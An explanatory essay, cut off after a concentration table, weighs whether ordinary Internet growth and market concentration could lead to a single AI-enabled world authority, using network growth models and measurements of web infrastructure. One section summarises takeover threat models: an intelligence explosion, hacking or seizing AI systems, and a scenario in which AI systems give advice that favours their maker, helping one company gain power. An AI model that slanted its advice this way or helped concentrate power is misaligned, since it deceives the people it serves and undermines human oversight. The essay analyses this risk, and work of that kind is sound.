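# Could ordinary Internet growth lead to a single AI-enabled authority?

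## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

The Internet is a network of separately owned networks. Telephone companies, universities, governments and technology firms each run their own part, and the parts work together because their owners follow shared technical standards. But a handful of companies now supply much of what people use the Internet for, and some of them also control most of the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). Could the Internet, by continuing to grow as it has so far, lead to a single authority that governs the world with the help of AI, and if so, is that outcome inevitable?

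"Ordinary growth" here means people signing up for services, firms building data centres and investors paying for cables. It excludes a coup, a conquest or an AI that suddenly improves itself beyond all rivals, even if one of these happened over the Internet.

### The layers and who runs them

Anyone who loads a web page relies on several layers of equipment and services, and different organisations run each one.

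Submarine cables are the bottom layer of the Internet. Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, counted 607 systems in service and 102 more planned. Groups of telephone carriers traditionally owned such cables jointly. Private builders entered in the late 1990s, and TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as major investors in new cables. Such companies move huge amounts of data between their own data centres, and by 2017 they had overtaken the traditional carriers as the largest users of international capacity (Mauldin, 2026, *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*).

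Routing determines which path a message takes across those cables, without a central map. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour's router compares the announcement with those it already holds, keeps the best path, and passes it on with itself as the next stop. Huston (*BGP in 2025*, 2026) counted about 77,900 networks taking part in January 2026, some 11,400 of which carry traffic for others. Each network's routing table is slightly different, so there is "no single authoritative view" of the whole. Huston also found that the average path between networks keeps getting shorter, a sign of what he calls "increasing centrality".

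Internet addresses and names have to be unique worldwide, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates them. It allocates blocks of addresses to five regional registries under policies that, according to ICANN, come from the registries' own open processes. The domain name system turns a name like example.org into a numeric address. It starts from a short master list, the root zone, which records who is responsible for each ending, such as .com or .uk. The American company Verisign maintains that list under an agreement with ICANN. Twelve organisations, including Verisign and ICANN, run the root servers that answer queries to it.

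The next layer is hosting and delivery. Cloud companies rent out the computers on which websites and applications run, and delivery networks keep copies of pages close to readers and absorb attacks. Platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and video sites, run on top of these services. Early services like email had many providers whose systems worked together. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, points out that a single company now typically runs each platform, with no interoperable alternative.

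AI services are the newest layer and have their own supply chain. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

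Official descriptions often use fewer layers. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Three layers of the internet* (2024) puts platforms, websites and AI applications in one "content layer" above a "logical layer" of protocols, names and addresses. The finer division is worth keeping because whether the Internet is centralised depends on the layer. Tens of thousands of organisations run routing, one coordinates names, and three run most AI computing.

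### Centralisation, chokepoint, authority, singleton

Centralisation is the concentration of an Internet function, such as hosting or naming, in one provider or a few. Nottingham gives the most careful definition in RFC 9518, which appears in the series where Internet engineers publish their standards, but presents his own views and is not itself a standard. He calls a function centralised when one entity or a small group can "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" it exclusively. A firm with half of a market does not have exclusive control if its customers could all leave next week. So market shares, which most measurements of the Internet report, are evidence of centralisation in Nottingham's sense but not proof of it.

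He distinguishes his own idea from technical and political centralisation. Technical centralisation means that one machine or cable is a single point of failure. Engineers know how to fix this by spreading the work over many machines, but doing so does not change who owns them. A company with many redundant data centres may still run them all with the same code, under the same management. Political centralisation means that one country can control how a function works across the whole Internet.

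A chokepoint is a provider or place that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. Concentrated functions often contain chokepoints, but a provider that can be replaced quickly is not one, however many depend on it. On 7 July 2025 a fire in the Ramses Central telecommunications building in Cairo disrupted Egypt's Internet service and halted trading on the stock exchange. Huston found evidence of the disruption in the global routing tables. The loss of the building harmed many people but gave nobody authority over them.

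Authority is the ability to issue commands that others follow because the consequences of refusing are too severe or because they accept the commands as legitimate. It is narrower than power, which Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A cloud company that raises its prices and keeps its customers has power in this sense. It would have authority if it could tell a newspaper among those customers what to print and the newspaper complied.

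The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency would have to be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It would also need effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

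Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that enforces itself. It could also contain an enormous variety of people and groups who pursue their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He also thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, mainly because of a historical trend towards larger units of organisation.

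"Lock-in" can mean two things. Switching-cost lock-in is dependence on a product or standard that is hard to leave but can end, as when a firm's staff have spent years learning one supplier's software. Permanent lock-in is a state of the world that, once reached, very probably persists for a very long time. Writers on AI easily confuse the two because a society might become unable to function without AI. Stead and Hobbs count such dependency among the ways power could become impossible to contest. But a society that cannot do without AI may still be free to change its supplier, much as a city that cannot do without electricity can change its power company. It comes to depend on one controller only if the alternatives disappear.

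### Four cases

A delivery network comes first, since it looks most like a private ruler of the web. Cloudflare, an American company, stands between websites and their visitors. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) puts it at 23.9 per cent of all websites on 16 July 2026, and at 83.9 per cent of the market for services of its type. The gap between the two figures arises because most sites use no such service; at the end of 2025, W3Techs (2025) put the share without one at 74.5 per cent, and the nearest competitor, Amazon's CloudFront, at 1.6 per cent of websites. (A count of websites also gives a dormant blog the same weight as a bank.)

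On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare's network failed, and visitors to its customers' sites got error pages. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the failure to a permissions change in one of the company's own databases. No attacker was involved. The disruption lasted hours, and Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* reports that it was the company's worst in six years.

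So the function is concentrated, and Cloudflare was a chokepoint for those hours. But its authority is slight by comparison, and it is nowhere near a singleton. It can drop a customer, which might seriously harm a site under attack, but the customer can go to a competitor or do without, as most of the web does. It can't stop rivals from existing, and it doesn't tax anyone.

ICANN is a stranger case, because the centralisation is deliberate. Names work worldwide only if there is one agreed list, which is why Nottingham gives the root zone as an example of centralisation that technology requires. In February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to use this position against Russia. Marby (2022), then ICANN's chief executive, restated the request in his reply as revoking Russia's country domains, arranging the revocation of the security certificates of sites within them, and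 shutting down root servers located in Russia. He refused, and Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off* quotes his statement that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority".

ICANN's refusal to revoke Russia's domain may have reflected inability as well as restraint. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Revisit of the Domain Name System After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), ICANN had no precedent for revoking a country's domain, and existing Russian names might have kept working unless it also coordinated the removal of their records. The root server operators state in their *FAQ* that they may politely decline or ignore requests to block a country. But they also promise to serve the official root list complete and unmodified, which, read literally, would oblige them to pass on a deletion that ICANN had made at the source. The chokepoint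 therefore looks real, and it is kept from becoming political authority mostly by rules and the expectation that ICANN will follow them. The Congressional Research Service also notes that within days of the refusal, two large American carriers ended their own services in Russia, which they could do without control over the global network.

By contrast, a government that uses a national firewall to filter what its residents can reach, as China's does, may have hundreds of Internet providers under its jurisdiction. No firm has to dominate, because the law binds them all. The government's authority is strong, backed by courts and police, and extends to foreign companies that want to reach the country's residents. Inside its borders, such a state easily meets Bostrom's requirement of control, including taxation. It does not meet the requirement of supremacy, because other states can threaten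 it and it cannot command them. It also falls short of political centralisation in Nottingham's sense, which would require control over the whole Internet.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad enough to include his own example of a moral code that enforces itself worldwide. Suppose a code tells its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can see who complies, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. This order has no provider, chokepoint or office. Bostrom would still call it a singleton, provided the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. A universal rule against theft would not be enough. One may doubt whether a code can be a "decision-making agency" when it provides no way to decide questions its followers never foresaw, and Bostrom admits that he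 uses "agency" broadly. For the question of an authority that governs by means of AI, the example matters mainly because it shows that a world order could be single without any part of the Internet being central.

### The argument in five premises

Concentration, command and supremacy do not always occur together. Cloudflare has concentration but little command, the firewall has command without concentration, and the moral code has supremacy with no firm or state behind it. Anyone who extrapolates from today's Internet to a single world authority therefore has to argue for each of the following steps, in order.

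1. *Concentration.* As the Internet grows in the ordinary way, its important functions gather in a few providers.
2. *Command.* Dependence on those providers becomes the power to command the people and institutions that depend on them.
3. *Removal of limits.* AI removes the limits that have so far kept any centre from governing a very large and complicated society in detail.
4. *One controller.* The few remaining controllers become one, through merger, defeat, agreement or gradual convergence.
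5. *Permanence.* The authority that results can prevent every later challenge, and so it lasts.

If all five hold, ordinary growth ends in a permanent, AI-enabled singleton.

Parts of this argument have serious defenders. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could make a few firms or governments rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and could weaken most people's ability to understand what is happening and resist. The profile treats these developments as reinforcing each other, since wealth buys political influence and confusion makes both wealth and influence easier to acquire. Stead and Hobbs describe a gradual route in which a country or laboratory builds up a lead in AI, and that lead then helps it get further ahead.

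Neither source's concern depends on the fourth premise, however. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration covers "a single actor or small group of actors", and 80,000 Hours worries about a small number of people making all the important decisions. If only the fourth premise failed, the world could be left with three or four unaccountable powers, each supreme over its own customers or citizens. That would not be a singleton, but few people would consider it a good outcome.

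The question also assumes continued growth, but growth in the number of networks has slowed since late 2020, and Huston suspects that many markets are saturated. He argues that for decades computing became so much cheaper each year that newcomers could start with better and cheaper equipment than incumbents, who had to keep expanding just to hold their position. That pressure on incumbents eases as progress in chips slows. If he is right, the Internet could become more concentrated while it grows less, and a trend line drawn through the years of rapid expansion would be a poor guide to both concentration and growth.

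### Possible, plausible, probable, inevitable

An outcome is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if each step towards it has a recognisable mechanism that could cause it. It is probable if it is more likely than not, and inevitable only if it will happen whatever people do. Writers on the future of the Internet often show that an outcome is plausible and then describe it as inevitable.

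Some arithmetic shows how far apart these are. The numbers that follow are an illustration and estimate nothing. Suppose each of the five premises has a probability of 0.8, which most people would call likely, and suppose for the moment that they are independent. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If each of the five premises has a probability of 0.6, the conclusion has a probability of about 0.08, even though each premise is more likely than not. Each premise would need a probability of about 0.87 for the conclusion to be as likely as not, and about 0.99 for it to be 95 per cent likely.

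It would be a mistake to take comfort from this too quickly. The premises are probably not independent. Imagine two equally likely worlds: in one, technology strongly favours scale and each premise has a probability of 0.95; in the other it does not, and each has 0.65. The average for every premise is still 0.8, but the chance that all five hold rises from 0.33 to about 0.44, because the conditions that make one premise true tend to make the others true. (If 0.8 already means "0.8, given that the earlier premises hold", the correlation is already in the numbers and 0.33 stands.)

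Alternative routes also raise the total probability. A state could command many providers by law, as the firewall case shows, and so bypass the first premise. Suppose another route has a probability of 0.2 and is independent of the five-step one. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (0.67 × 0.8), or about 0.46. If the other route is a treaty or a war, this figure is the chance of a single authority from any cause, and the increase does not come from ordinary growth.

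The choice of five steps is also somewhat arbitrary. Splitting the same argument into ten steps and giving each a default probability of 0.8 lowers the product to 0.11, although nothing in the world has changed. The calculation is much more useful for finding the most doubtful premise than for forecasting.

The argument shows on its own that a single authority is inevitable only if all five premises hold on every course history could still take. If a premise fails on some courses, a defender can propose another route to a single authority, but the premises of that route must then hold on all of those courses. One feasible course on which power stays divided would refute inevitability, though it would not show that a single authority is improbable. 80,000 Hours takes roughly this position. It ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and also holds that it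 is not inevitable, because almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, has an interest in preventing it.

The best argument that a singleton is inevitable is that even a small chance adds up over time. If each century brought a 5 per cent chance of a permanent singleton, and nothing could undo one, the cumulative chance would pass one half after 14 centuries and 90 per cent after 45. But this assumes that the risk in each period never shrinks towards zero, and that the world could not first settle into some other lasting condition, such as a durable division of power or the spread of independent colonies into space. Bostrom does not count a government of Earth as a singleton while such colonies are within reach. The argument depends mostly on the singleton being permanent, because if it could fall, the world could go in and out of that condition indefinitely.

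### Why a sudden takeover is a different route

Much of the writing on AI and power concerns a faster process. In this scenario, an AI system becomes able to do AI research, its improved successor does the research better, and within months or less one developer is far ahead of everyone else. 80,000 Hours calls this an intelligence explosion. Stead and Hobbs list it as a rapid route to power, alongside instantaneous routes such as hacking AI systems or seizing control of them by force.

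All of this differs from ordinary growth in more than speed. A developer that could overpower governments outright would not need market share or customers who find it expensive to leave. The argument would then not need its first two premises, and the developer would make the fourth true by force. Evidence about Internet markets would be of very little help in assessing the danger, which would depend on how strongly AI can accelerate its own improvement and how closely rivals follow.

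Ordinary growth may still create the conditions for such an authority. Commerce pays for the chips and data centres that such an AI would run on, and concentrates them among a few owners. Adoption puts AI into ministries, banks and armies, where somebody could later misuse it. The two processes are hard to separate in the invented scenario that 80,000 Hours uses to illustrate its concern. The sudden part comes in 2029, when a company's AI reaches the level of human researchers. The next six years consist largely of seats on a government council, a merger, growing tax revenues and advice from AI systems that favour their maker. By 2035 the company's executives are able to seize control openly but do not need to.

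A useful test for mixed cases like this one is whether the same growth would have led to a single authority without the sudden jump. If not, the jump was the decisive cause, although growth provided the means.

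## When network growth produces one dominant hub

The first premise is that ordinary growth concentrates the Internet's important functions in a few providers. The usual argument is that the largest page or service should keep pulling ahead until it has nearly everything, because people link to pages that many others have linked to and join services that their friends already use. Whether this happens depends on how strong the feedback is. In some of the simple cases that physicists, mathematicians and economists have worked out, the leader's share shrinks as the network grows.

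### Proportional growth and the shrinking hub

The best-known model of such growth is preferential attachment. In 1999 the physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, described a network of nodes, such as web pages, that grows by repeating two steps:

1. A new node arrives with a fixed number of links, m.
2. Each of those links goes to an older node. An older node's chance of receiving it is proportional to the number of links it already has.

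A page with 100 links is therefore ten times as likely to receive the next one as a page with 10. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces this idea to a network model that Price published in 1976 and to older work on growth by Yule and Simon.

The size of the largest hub takes only a few lines to work out. After t steps the network has about t nodes and mt links. Every link has two ends, so there are 2mt link ends in total. A node with k links holds k of those ends, and m new links arrive at each step, so the node gains on average

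m × k / (2mt) = k / (2t)

links per step. In percentage terms this is half as fast as the network itself grows, and something that grows at half the network's percentage rate grows as the square root of the network's size. A node that arrived at step tᵢ with m links will have m√(t/tᵢ) links by step t. The oldest node, with tᵢ = 1, will have m√t.

Barabási and Albert give this growth formula but don't calculate the hub's share of links. The hub has m√t of the network's 2mt link ends, a share of 1/(2√t). This share falls from 0.05 per cent at a million nodes to 0.0016 per cent at a billion, because the hub's links increase about 32-fold while the network grows 1,000-fold.

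A hub's share of links can fall in this model even though the rich get richer, because every new link has one end on an old node and the other on the newcomer. Suppose a hub holds 10 per cent of all link ends. It gets about ten of the next 100 links. But those links have 200 ends, and 100 of them automatically belong to newcomers, so the hub gets only 5 per cent of the new ends and its share falls. The model thus assumes that newcomers start with some popularity of their own, which is reasonable for web pages, since they both give and receive links, but a poor assumption for cloud hosting, where most new customers never become hosting companies.

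### Two ways to get one winner

The shrinking share also depends on attachment being exactly proportional. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, 2000) makes a node's chance of receiving a new link proportional to k^γ, where k is the number of links it already has. Setting γ = 1 gives proportional attachment, while at γ = 2 a node with ten times as many links as another is a hundred times as likely to receive a new one.

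"Connectivity of Growing Random Networks" models a network in which each new node links to an existing node with probability proportional to that node's number of links raised to the power γ. It finds that if γ is above 1, a single node ends up linked to nearly every other. If γ is above 2, there is some chance that the first node receives every link, and at γ = 3 the paper's formula gives a chance of about 27 per cent. If γ is below 1, the largest hub's share of links falls faster as the network grows than it does under proportional attachment (γ = 1).

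In another case near the boundary, attachment is proportional for well-connected nodes but follows some other rule for nodes with few links. The number of nodes with k links then falls off as k to the power −ν. Researchers call this pattern a power law and call networks that have it "scale-free". The largest hub grows as t to the power 1/(ν − 1). In Barabási and Albert's basic model ν is 3, so the largest hub again grows as the square root of t, but they measured a ν of about 2.1 on the web. If the web grew by a process of this kind, its largest hub would grow as t to the power 0.91, and expansion from a million pages to a billion would cut the hub's share by only about half. The tiny percentages in the basic model are therefore much less reassuring than they seem.

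It's hard to tell from data which case applies. Krapivsky and colleagues looked at 783,339 scientific papers with 6.7 million citations between them. The most cited paper had 8,904 citations, or 0.13 per cent of the total. That maximum fitted γ of about 0.86 and the near-proportional case with ν of about 2.5 equally well.

A network with γ above 1 can have many hubs, none of them dominant, for a very long time. In *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment*, Krapivsky and Krioukov (2008) showed that such a model can reproduce the Internet's structure at its actual size, provided it includes some strong structural constraints, such as the tendency of well-connected nodes to link to one another. If the same kind of growth continued without limit, almost every node would have only a few links. The presence of many hubs in today's Internet therefore doesn't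 rule out that one of them will eventually dominate.

The other way to get one winner is quality. *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks* (Bianconi and Barabási, 2001) gives each node a "fitness", which could stand for a page's content or a company's products. A node's attractiveness is its fitness multiplied by its number of links. A late arrival that is fitter than the old hubs can therefore overtake them, which never happens on average in the basic model.

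A node can overtake the others without gaining a monopoly. Even the fittest node's share of links usually falls towards zero as the network grows, because nodes that are nearly as fit keep arriving. But if nodes close to the maximum fitness are rare enough, the fittest node keeps a fixed fraction of all links however large the network becomes. (If the density of nodes near a maximum fitness of 1 falls off as (1 − η) to the power λ, where η is fitness, they are rare enough when λ exceeds 1.) The name in the title comes from physics, where a similar equation describes a gas in which a sizeable fraction of the particles collects in the lowest energy state.

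Bianconi and Barabási thought Microsoft's hold on operating systems resembled this case. They were unsure about the web, where a survey of more than 200 million pages had found one with about ten million links. In their model, a company can hold its share of a growing market only if hardly any newcomer comes close to matching its product, so having the best product is not enough.

### Arthur's urn

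A different model is needed for customers who choose between existing suppliers. *A Generalized Urn Problem and Its Applications*, a 1983 paper by Artur (the economist W. Brian Arthur), Ermol'ev and Kaniovskii, presents one. The spellings are those of the English translation from Russian. In the model, managers choose between technologies A and B. Each one asks a few randomly selected managers who have already chosen, and follows the majority. The process works like an urn of white and black balls, in which each ball represents a past choice and every new manager adds another.

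Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and each manager asks just one predecessor. A's chance of winning the next manager equals its current share. That share swings widely at first, then settles as the urn fills and each new ball changes it less. It settles at a random level, and in this version every final split is equally likely. Because no newcomers bring shares of their own, the leader's share doesn't tend to shrink, but it doesn't tend to grow either.

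Now let each manager ask three predecessors. If A has a share x of past choices, the chance that at least two of the three chose A is

3x²(1 − x) + x³.

A leader with 60 per cent of past choices wins 64.8 per cent of new ones, and a leader with 70 per cent wins 78.4 per cent, so its advantage grows as its share rises. Arthur and his colleagues proved that the share ends at either 0 or 100 per cent with probability one. They also showed that the market settles at an even split if managers deliberately pick whichever technology is in the minority. Customers who buy from a smaller supplier to avoid depending on the larger one would push a market towards an even split.

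When two competitors start level, chance determines which one wins, but its influence is mostly early. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) shows that once an urn holds a substantial fraction of all the balls it will ever hold, the rest of its path is close to predictable. The paper points to the same contrast in experiments by van de Rijt, where people answered questions while seeing how many earlier participants had given each answer. The counts started from zero in one version, while in another the experimenters gave one answer a head start of about 110 to 10. Luck may therefore explain why one company leads its rival today, but it doesn't follow that luck will soon replace the leader.

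*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) explains why people follow the majority by increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful, cheaper or more reliable as more people adopt it. In Arthur's model, half the adopters naturally prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each group values its preferred technology at 10 units more than the other, and each adopter adds 0.1 units to the value of the technology they choose. Once B is more than 100 adopters ahead, even people who naturally prefer A choose B, so every later adopter does too. The lead changes at random until either technology passes this limit, and the winner isn't necessarily the better one. After that, a small subsidy for the losing technology no longer changes anyone's choice.

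Arthur allowed that two competing technologies can both survive if the benefits of wider adoption level off. He also assumed that the technologies were open to all, with no patents or trade secrets. His opening example is an island where drivers may use either side of the road. Everyone eventually settles on the same side, but nobody owns that side or can charge for it. The winner in Arthur's model is a standard, and a company wins only if it controls that standard.

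### What a larger network is worth

Communication services get increasing returns mainly from the network effect, in which a service becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. How fast its usefulness grows has long been disputed.

One estimate of how a network's value grows is Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, a pioneer of the Ethernet standard for local networks. Since n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the network's value should grow roughly as n squared. In *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, Metcalfe recalls using the idea on a slide around 1980 to persuade early customers to build networks larger than a certain "critical mass".

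Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) thought this a large overestimate, since most people have no wish to talk to most other people. They proposed n log n instead. *Exploring Network Economics* (2011) describes one way to reach that formula. Each user ranks the others by how much they value being able to contact them, and the second is assumed to be worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total for each user is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to the natural logarithm of n, so a network of n users is worth about n log n. In 2006 Odlyzko and Tilly made the case to a wider audience in an article with Bob Briscoe, where they blamed "Metcalfe-fueled optimism" for much of the artificial value of dot-com companies (Converge Digest, 2006).

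The value gained by merging two equal networks depends heavily on the formula used. If each network has n users, under Metcalfe's rule they are worth 2n² apart and (2n)² = 4n² together, so the merger adds 100 per cent. Under the n log n rule they are worth 2n log n apart and 2n log(2n) together, so the merger adds log 2 divided by log n, or about 5 per cent when each network has a million users.

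The same formulas measure how far ahead the leader is. If one service has a million users and a rival has 100,000, the larger service is worth ten times as much to each of its users under Metcalfe's rule, and the rival would need an extraordinary product to compensate. Under n log n it is worth only 20 per cent more, and a somewhat better or cheaper rival could win people over. The n log n formula probably understates the rival's difficulty, because it assumes that even a small network contains the people each user most wants to reach. Someone whose whole family uses the larger service would lose far more by leaving than this formula implies.

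Researchers have not settled on either rule. Van Hove (2016) re-examined an earlier test that had favoured n log n, corrected what he saw as its flaws, and found that n squared fitted the data better.

Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly also argued that if Metcalfe were right, two networks should connect regardless of their relative sizes, yet networks often refuse. If the million-user service connects to its rival with 100,000 users, the members of each service gain the same total amount under Metcalfe's rule. Under n log n, the smaller service's members gain about two and a half times as much in total as the larger one's, so the larger service may see little reason to agree. Van Hove (2014) calls the argument flawed. A large service could also refuse under either rule because it expects the smaller one's users to give up and join it.

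### Email and closed networks

Merging those two million-user networks creates a gain because their users can then reach one another. The users will gain just as much if the two companies remain separate and adopt a common standard.

Email works this way, because a customer of a tiny provider can write to a customer of the largest one. In the formulas above, n is therefore the number of all email users, and a provider with 1 per cent of them offers the same reach as one with 50 per cent. On a closed social network, n is the number of that company's own members, and anyone who leaves can no longer reach them through it.

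Interoperability, the ability of separately owned services to work together through shared standards, leaves the network effect as strong as before but stops it from favouring any particular owner. In terms of Arthur's urn, the network effect no longer makes the next customer's choice of provider depend on the providers' present shares. Those shares may still matter for other reasons. A large email provider, for example, can spread its costs over more customers and has more spam to learn from. Interoperability therefore weakens winner-take-all growth but does not guarantee that providers will be of similar size.

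Railways are an older example. The economic history article *Path dependence* explains that a track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more of the connecting lines use it. Because separately owned railways can adopt the same gauge, nearly all of a continent's track could converge on one gauge while dozens of companies ran the trains.

Users do not always get a common standard, even when it would benefit them. In a comment on the n log n article, Brad Templeton observed that separate email "islands" had entirely vanished, whereas instant messaging was still mostly a set of islands, the largest of which was AOL's. Yahoo and Microsoft had agreed to connect theirs, and Google had launched its own with an open standard. The services had similar network effects, but their owners made different decisions about connecting them. A leading company that gains little from connecting has a motive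 to stay closed, which is one reason some governments consider requiring interoperability.

Closed networks can still lose their lead. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute cites Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of a company that got ahead and went on to dominate, but Myspace had been the larger network. Its users eventually left despite the switching costs.

### How well the models fit the Internet

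Doyle and colleagues objected in 2005 that network models of this kind fit the real Internet poorly. A router has a fixed number of ports and can handle only so much traffic, so it can't keep gaining links just because it already has many, as preferential attachment requires. The router with the most links may also not be the central one. It may sit at the edge of the network and collect hundreds of slow household lines, while a router in the core handles a few very fast links.

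A broader statistical objection comes from *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), in which Broido and Clauset tested nearly 1,000 real networks from many fields for the power law that preferential attachment produces. They found few genuine cases, and 43 per cent of the networks showed no direct or indirect evidence of the pattern. Some technological networks showed somewhat stronger evidence of it. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) disputes that such networks are rare. It argues that real networks are too small to show a clean power law even if their growth would produce one, and that many pass a test that allows for their size. It also cites Voitalov and colleagues, who found scale-free networks to be "definitely not rare" once they let the least-connected nodes deviate from the pattern. The disagreement is partly about how strict the definition should be.

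Knowing whether the Internet's links follow a power law would not settle whether its growth produces one dominant hub. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* warns that people often take a power law as evidence of preferential attachment, though random networks can have the same distribution of links and differ greatly in other ways. A market with three suppliers of equal size has no power law but is still highly concentrated. A web page with ten million incoming links also has no control over the pages that link to it, whereas a hosting company can cut off its customers.

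If the basic model describes the Internet poorly, its reassuring figure of 0.0016 per cent can't be relied on either. Some conditional results still hold, because they don't depend on the shape of any link distribution. If a leader keeps attracting newcomers more than in proportion to its size, it ends up with nearly all of them. If the attraction is only proportional, or the benefits of size level off, or rivals can share the network effect through a common standard, growth can continue indefinitely without a single winner. So growth alone does not make one dominant provider inevitable, although it can produce one under conditions that are quite common in business. Which condition holds may well differ between cables, hosting, naming and social networks, and providers' actual shares of each function are much better evidence of this than any count of links.

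## How concentrated the Internet is today

Growth alone doesn't determine how concentrated a function becomes, so checking the first premise requires measurements of who supplies what. The most thorough measurements for the web come from Stanford University. *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the networking conference SIGCOMM, covers the 10,000 most visited websites in each of 150 countries and records which organisations those sites depend on.

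### A score for concentration

The lists came from Google's data on what users of its Chrome browser visit, and contained about 588,000 different domains. In May 2023 the researchers looked up three things for each site:

- the network that delivers its home page to visitors, which they call its hosting provider
- the network that runs its domain name servers
- its certificate authority, the organisation that vouches for a site's identity so that browsers can open an encrypted connection to it.

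"Hosting" here means the last step in delivering a site to its visitors. If a site uses Cloudflare, the study counts Cloudflare as the host, even if the site's owner stores the content with another company.

Earlier studies mostly added up the shares of the five or ten largest providers, which can hide a lot. In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong the top five serve 59 per cent of popular sites. But Azerbaijan's two largest have 42 and 5 per cent, while Hong Kong's have 33 and 12, so Azerbaijan depends much more on a single company. Habib and colleagues wanted a score that would register the difference. They imagined a web in which every site has a provider to itself, and measured how far each country is from it. The formula is short:

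score = (sum of the squared shares of all providers) − 1/(number of sites)

With 10,000 sites, the last term is only 0.0001. The rest is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to assess mergers. The score is almost exactly the chance that two sites picked at random have the same provider.

If one provider serves 60 per cent of sites and forty others serve 1 per cent each, the squared shares add up to 0.6² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.36 + 0.004 = 0.364. Nearly all of that score comes from the large provider. If no provider has more than 14 per cent, each squared share is at most 0.14 times the share itself. The shares add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 0.14.

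Thailand and Iran are real examples of these two cases. Thailand has the highest hosting score, 0.3548, and Cloudflare serves 60 per cent of its popular sites. The score is slightly below 0.36 because the 60 is rounded up. Iran has the lowest score, 0.0411. Its largest provider has 14 per cent, and the score is far below the ceiling because the other providers are mostly much smaller. The number of providers matters little. Iran has 444, which is more than Thailand's 328 but fewer than the 834 in the United States.

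The United States is the median country for hosting concentration, at 0.1358. Under the merger guidelines that Habib and colleagues quote, a market below 0.10 is competitive and one above 0.18 is highly concentrated. By that standard, 33 of the 150 countries had highly concentrated hosting in 2023, 32 had competitive hosting, and 85 were in between.

A government can still control the Internet centrally in a country with a low concentration score. Iran, the least concentrated country of all, spent much of early 2026 offline because of two nationwide shutdowns, which Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) lists as directed by the government. As with the national firewall, the state didn't need a dominant company to impose them.

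### Many local centres or one global one

A country's websites can also be concentrated on a company little known abroad. SuperHosting.BG serves 22 per cent of popular sites in Bulgaria, and a provider called UAB serves the same share in Lithuania. That share adds about 0.05 to each country's score, roughly two-fifths of the total. Habib and colleagues point out that both companies contribute more to centralisation in their home countries than Google or Akamai, a large American delivery network, and that studies of worldwide market share had missed them.

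High concentration within countries need not produce a global centre. If each of the 150 countries had a different domestic company with 60 per cent of its sites, and people in different countries visited entirely different sites, every country would score about 0.36, about the same as Thailand, but no company would have more than 0.4 per cent of the total.

Cloudflare is the largest provider in every country except Japan, where Amazon leads, so most of the concentration that Habib and colleagues measured has the same company behind it. National providers such as SuperHosting.BG and UAB are evidence that concentration can also be local, but both come second to Cloudflare. A country's concentration score closely follows the combined share of the two American companies, Cloudflare and Amazon, with a correlation of 0.90. Large regional providers usually lower the score because they take sites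 that would otherwise go to those two.

Counting companies also misses dependence on a foreign country. Turkmenistan has the second-lowest hosting score, but local providers serve 4 per cent of its popular sites, while Russian providers serve 33 per cent. American companies together serve more sites than companies from any other country in all but five places: Iran, Czechia, Russia, Hungary and Belarus. If a country relies on many medium-sized foreign providers, a government with jurisdiction over them could matter more to it than any one provider.

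### Certificates and names

Certificate authorities are far more concentrated than hosting companies. The sites in the study used more than ten thousand hosting providers but only 45 certificate authorities, and seven of those accounted for 98 per cent of sites. Habib and colleagues score each function separately, and a country can be at opposite ends of the rankings for hosting and certificate authorities.

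| Country | Hosting | Domain name servers | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 0.355 | 0.337 | 0.224 |
| United States | 0.136 | 0.122 | 0.210 |
| Bulgaria | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.220 |
| Slovakia | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.330 |
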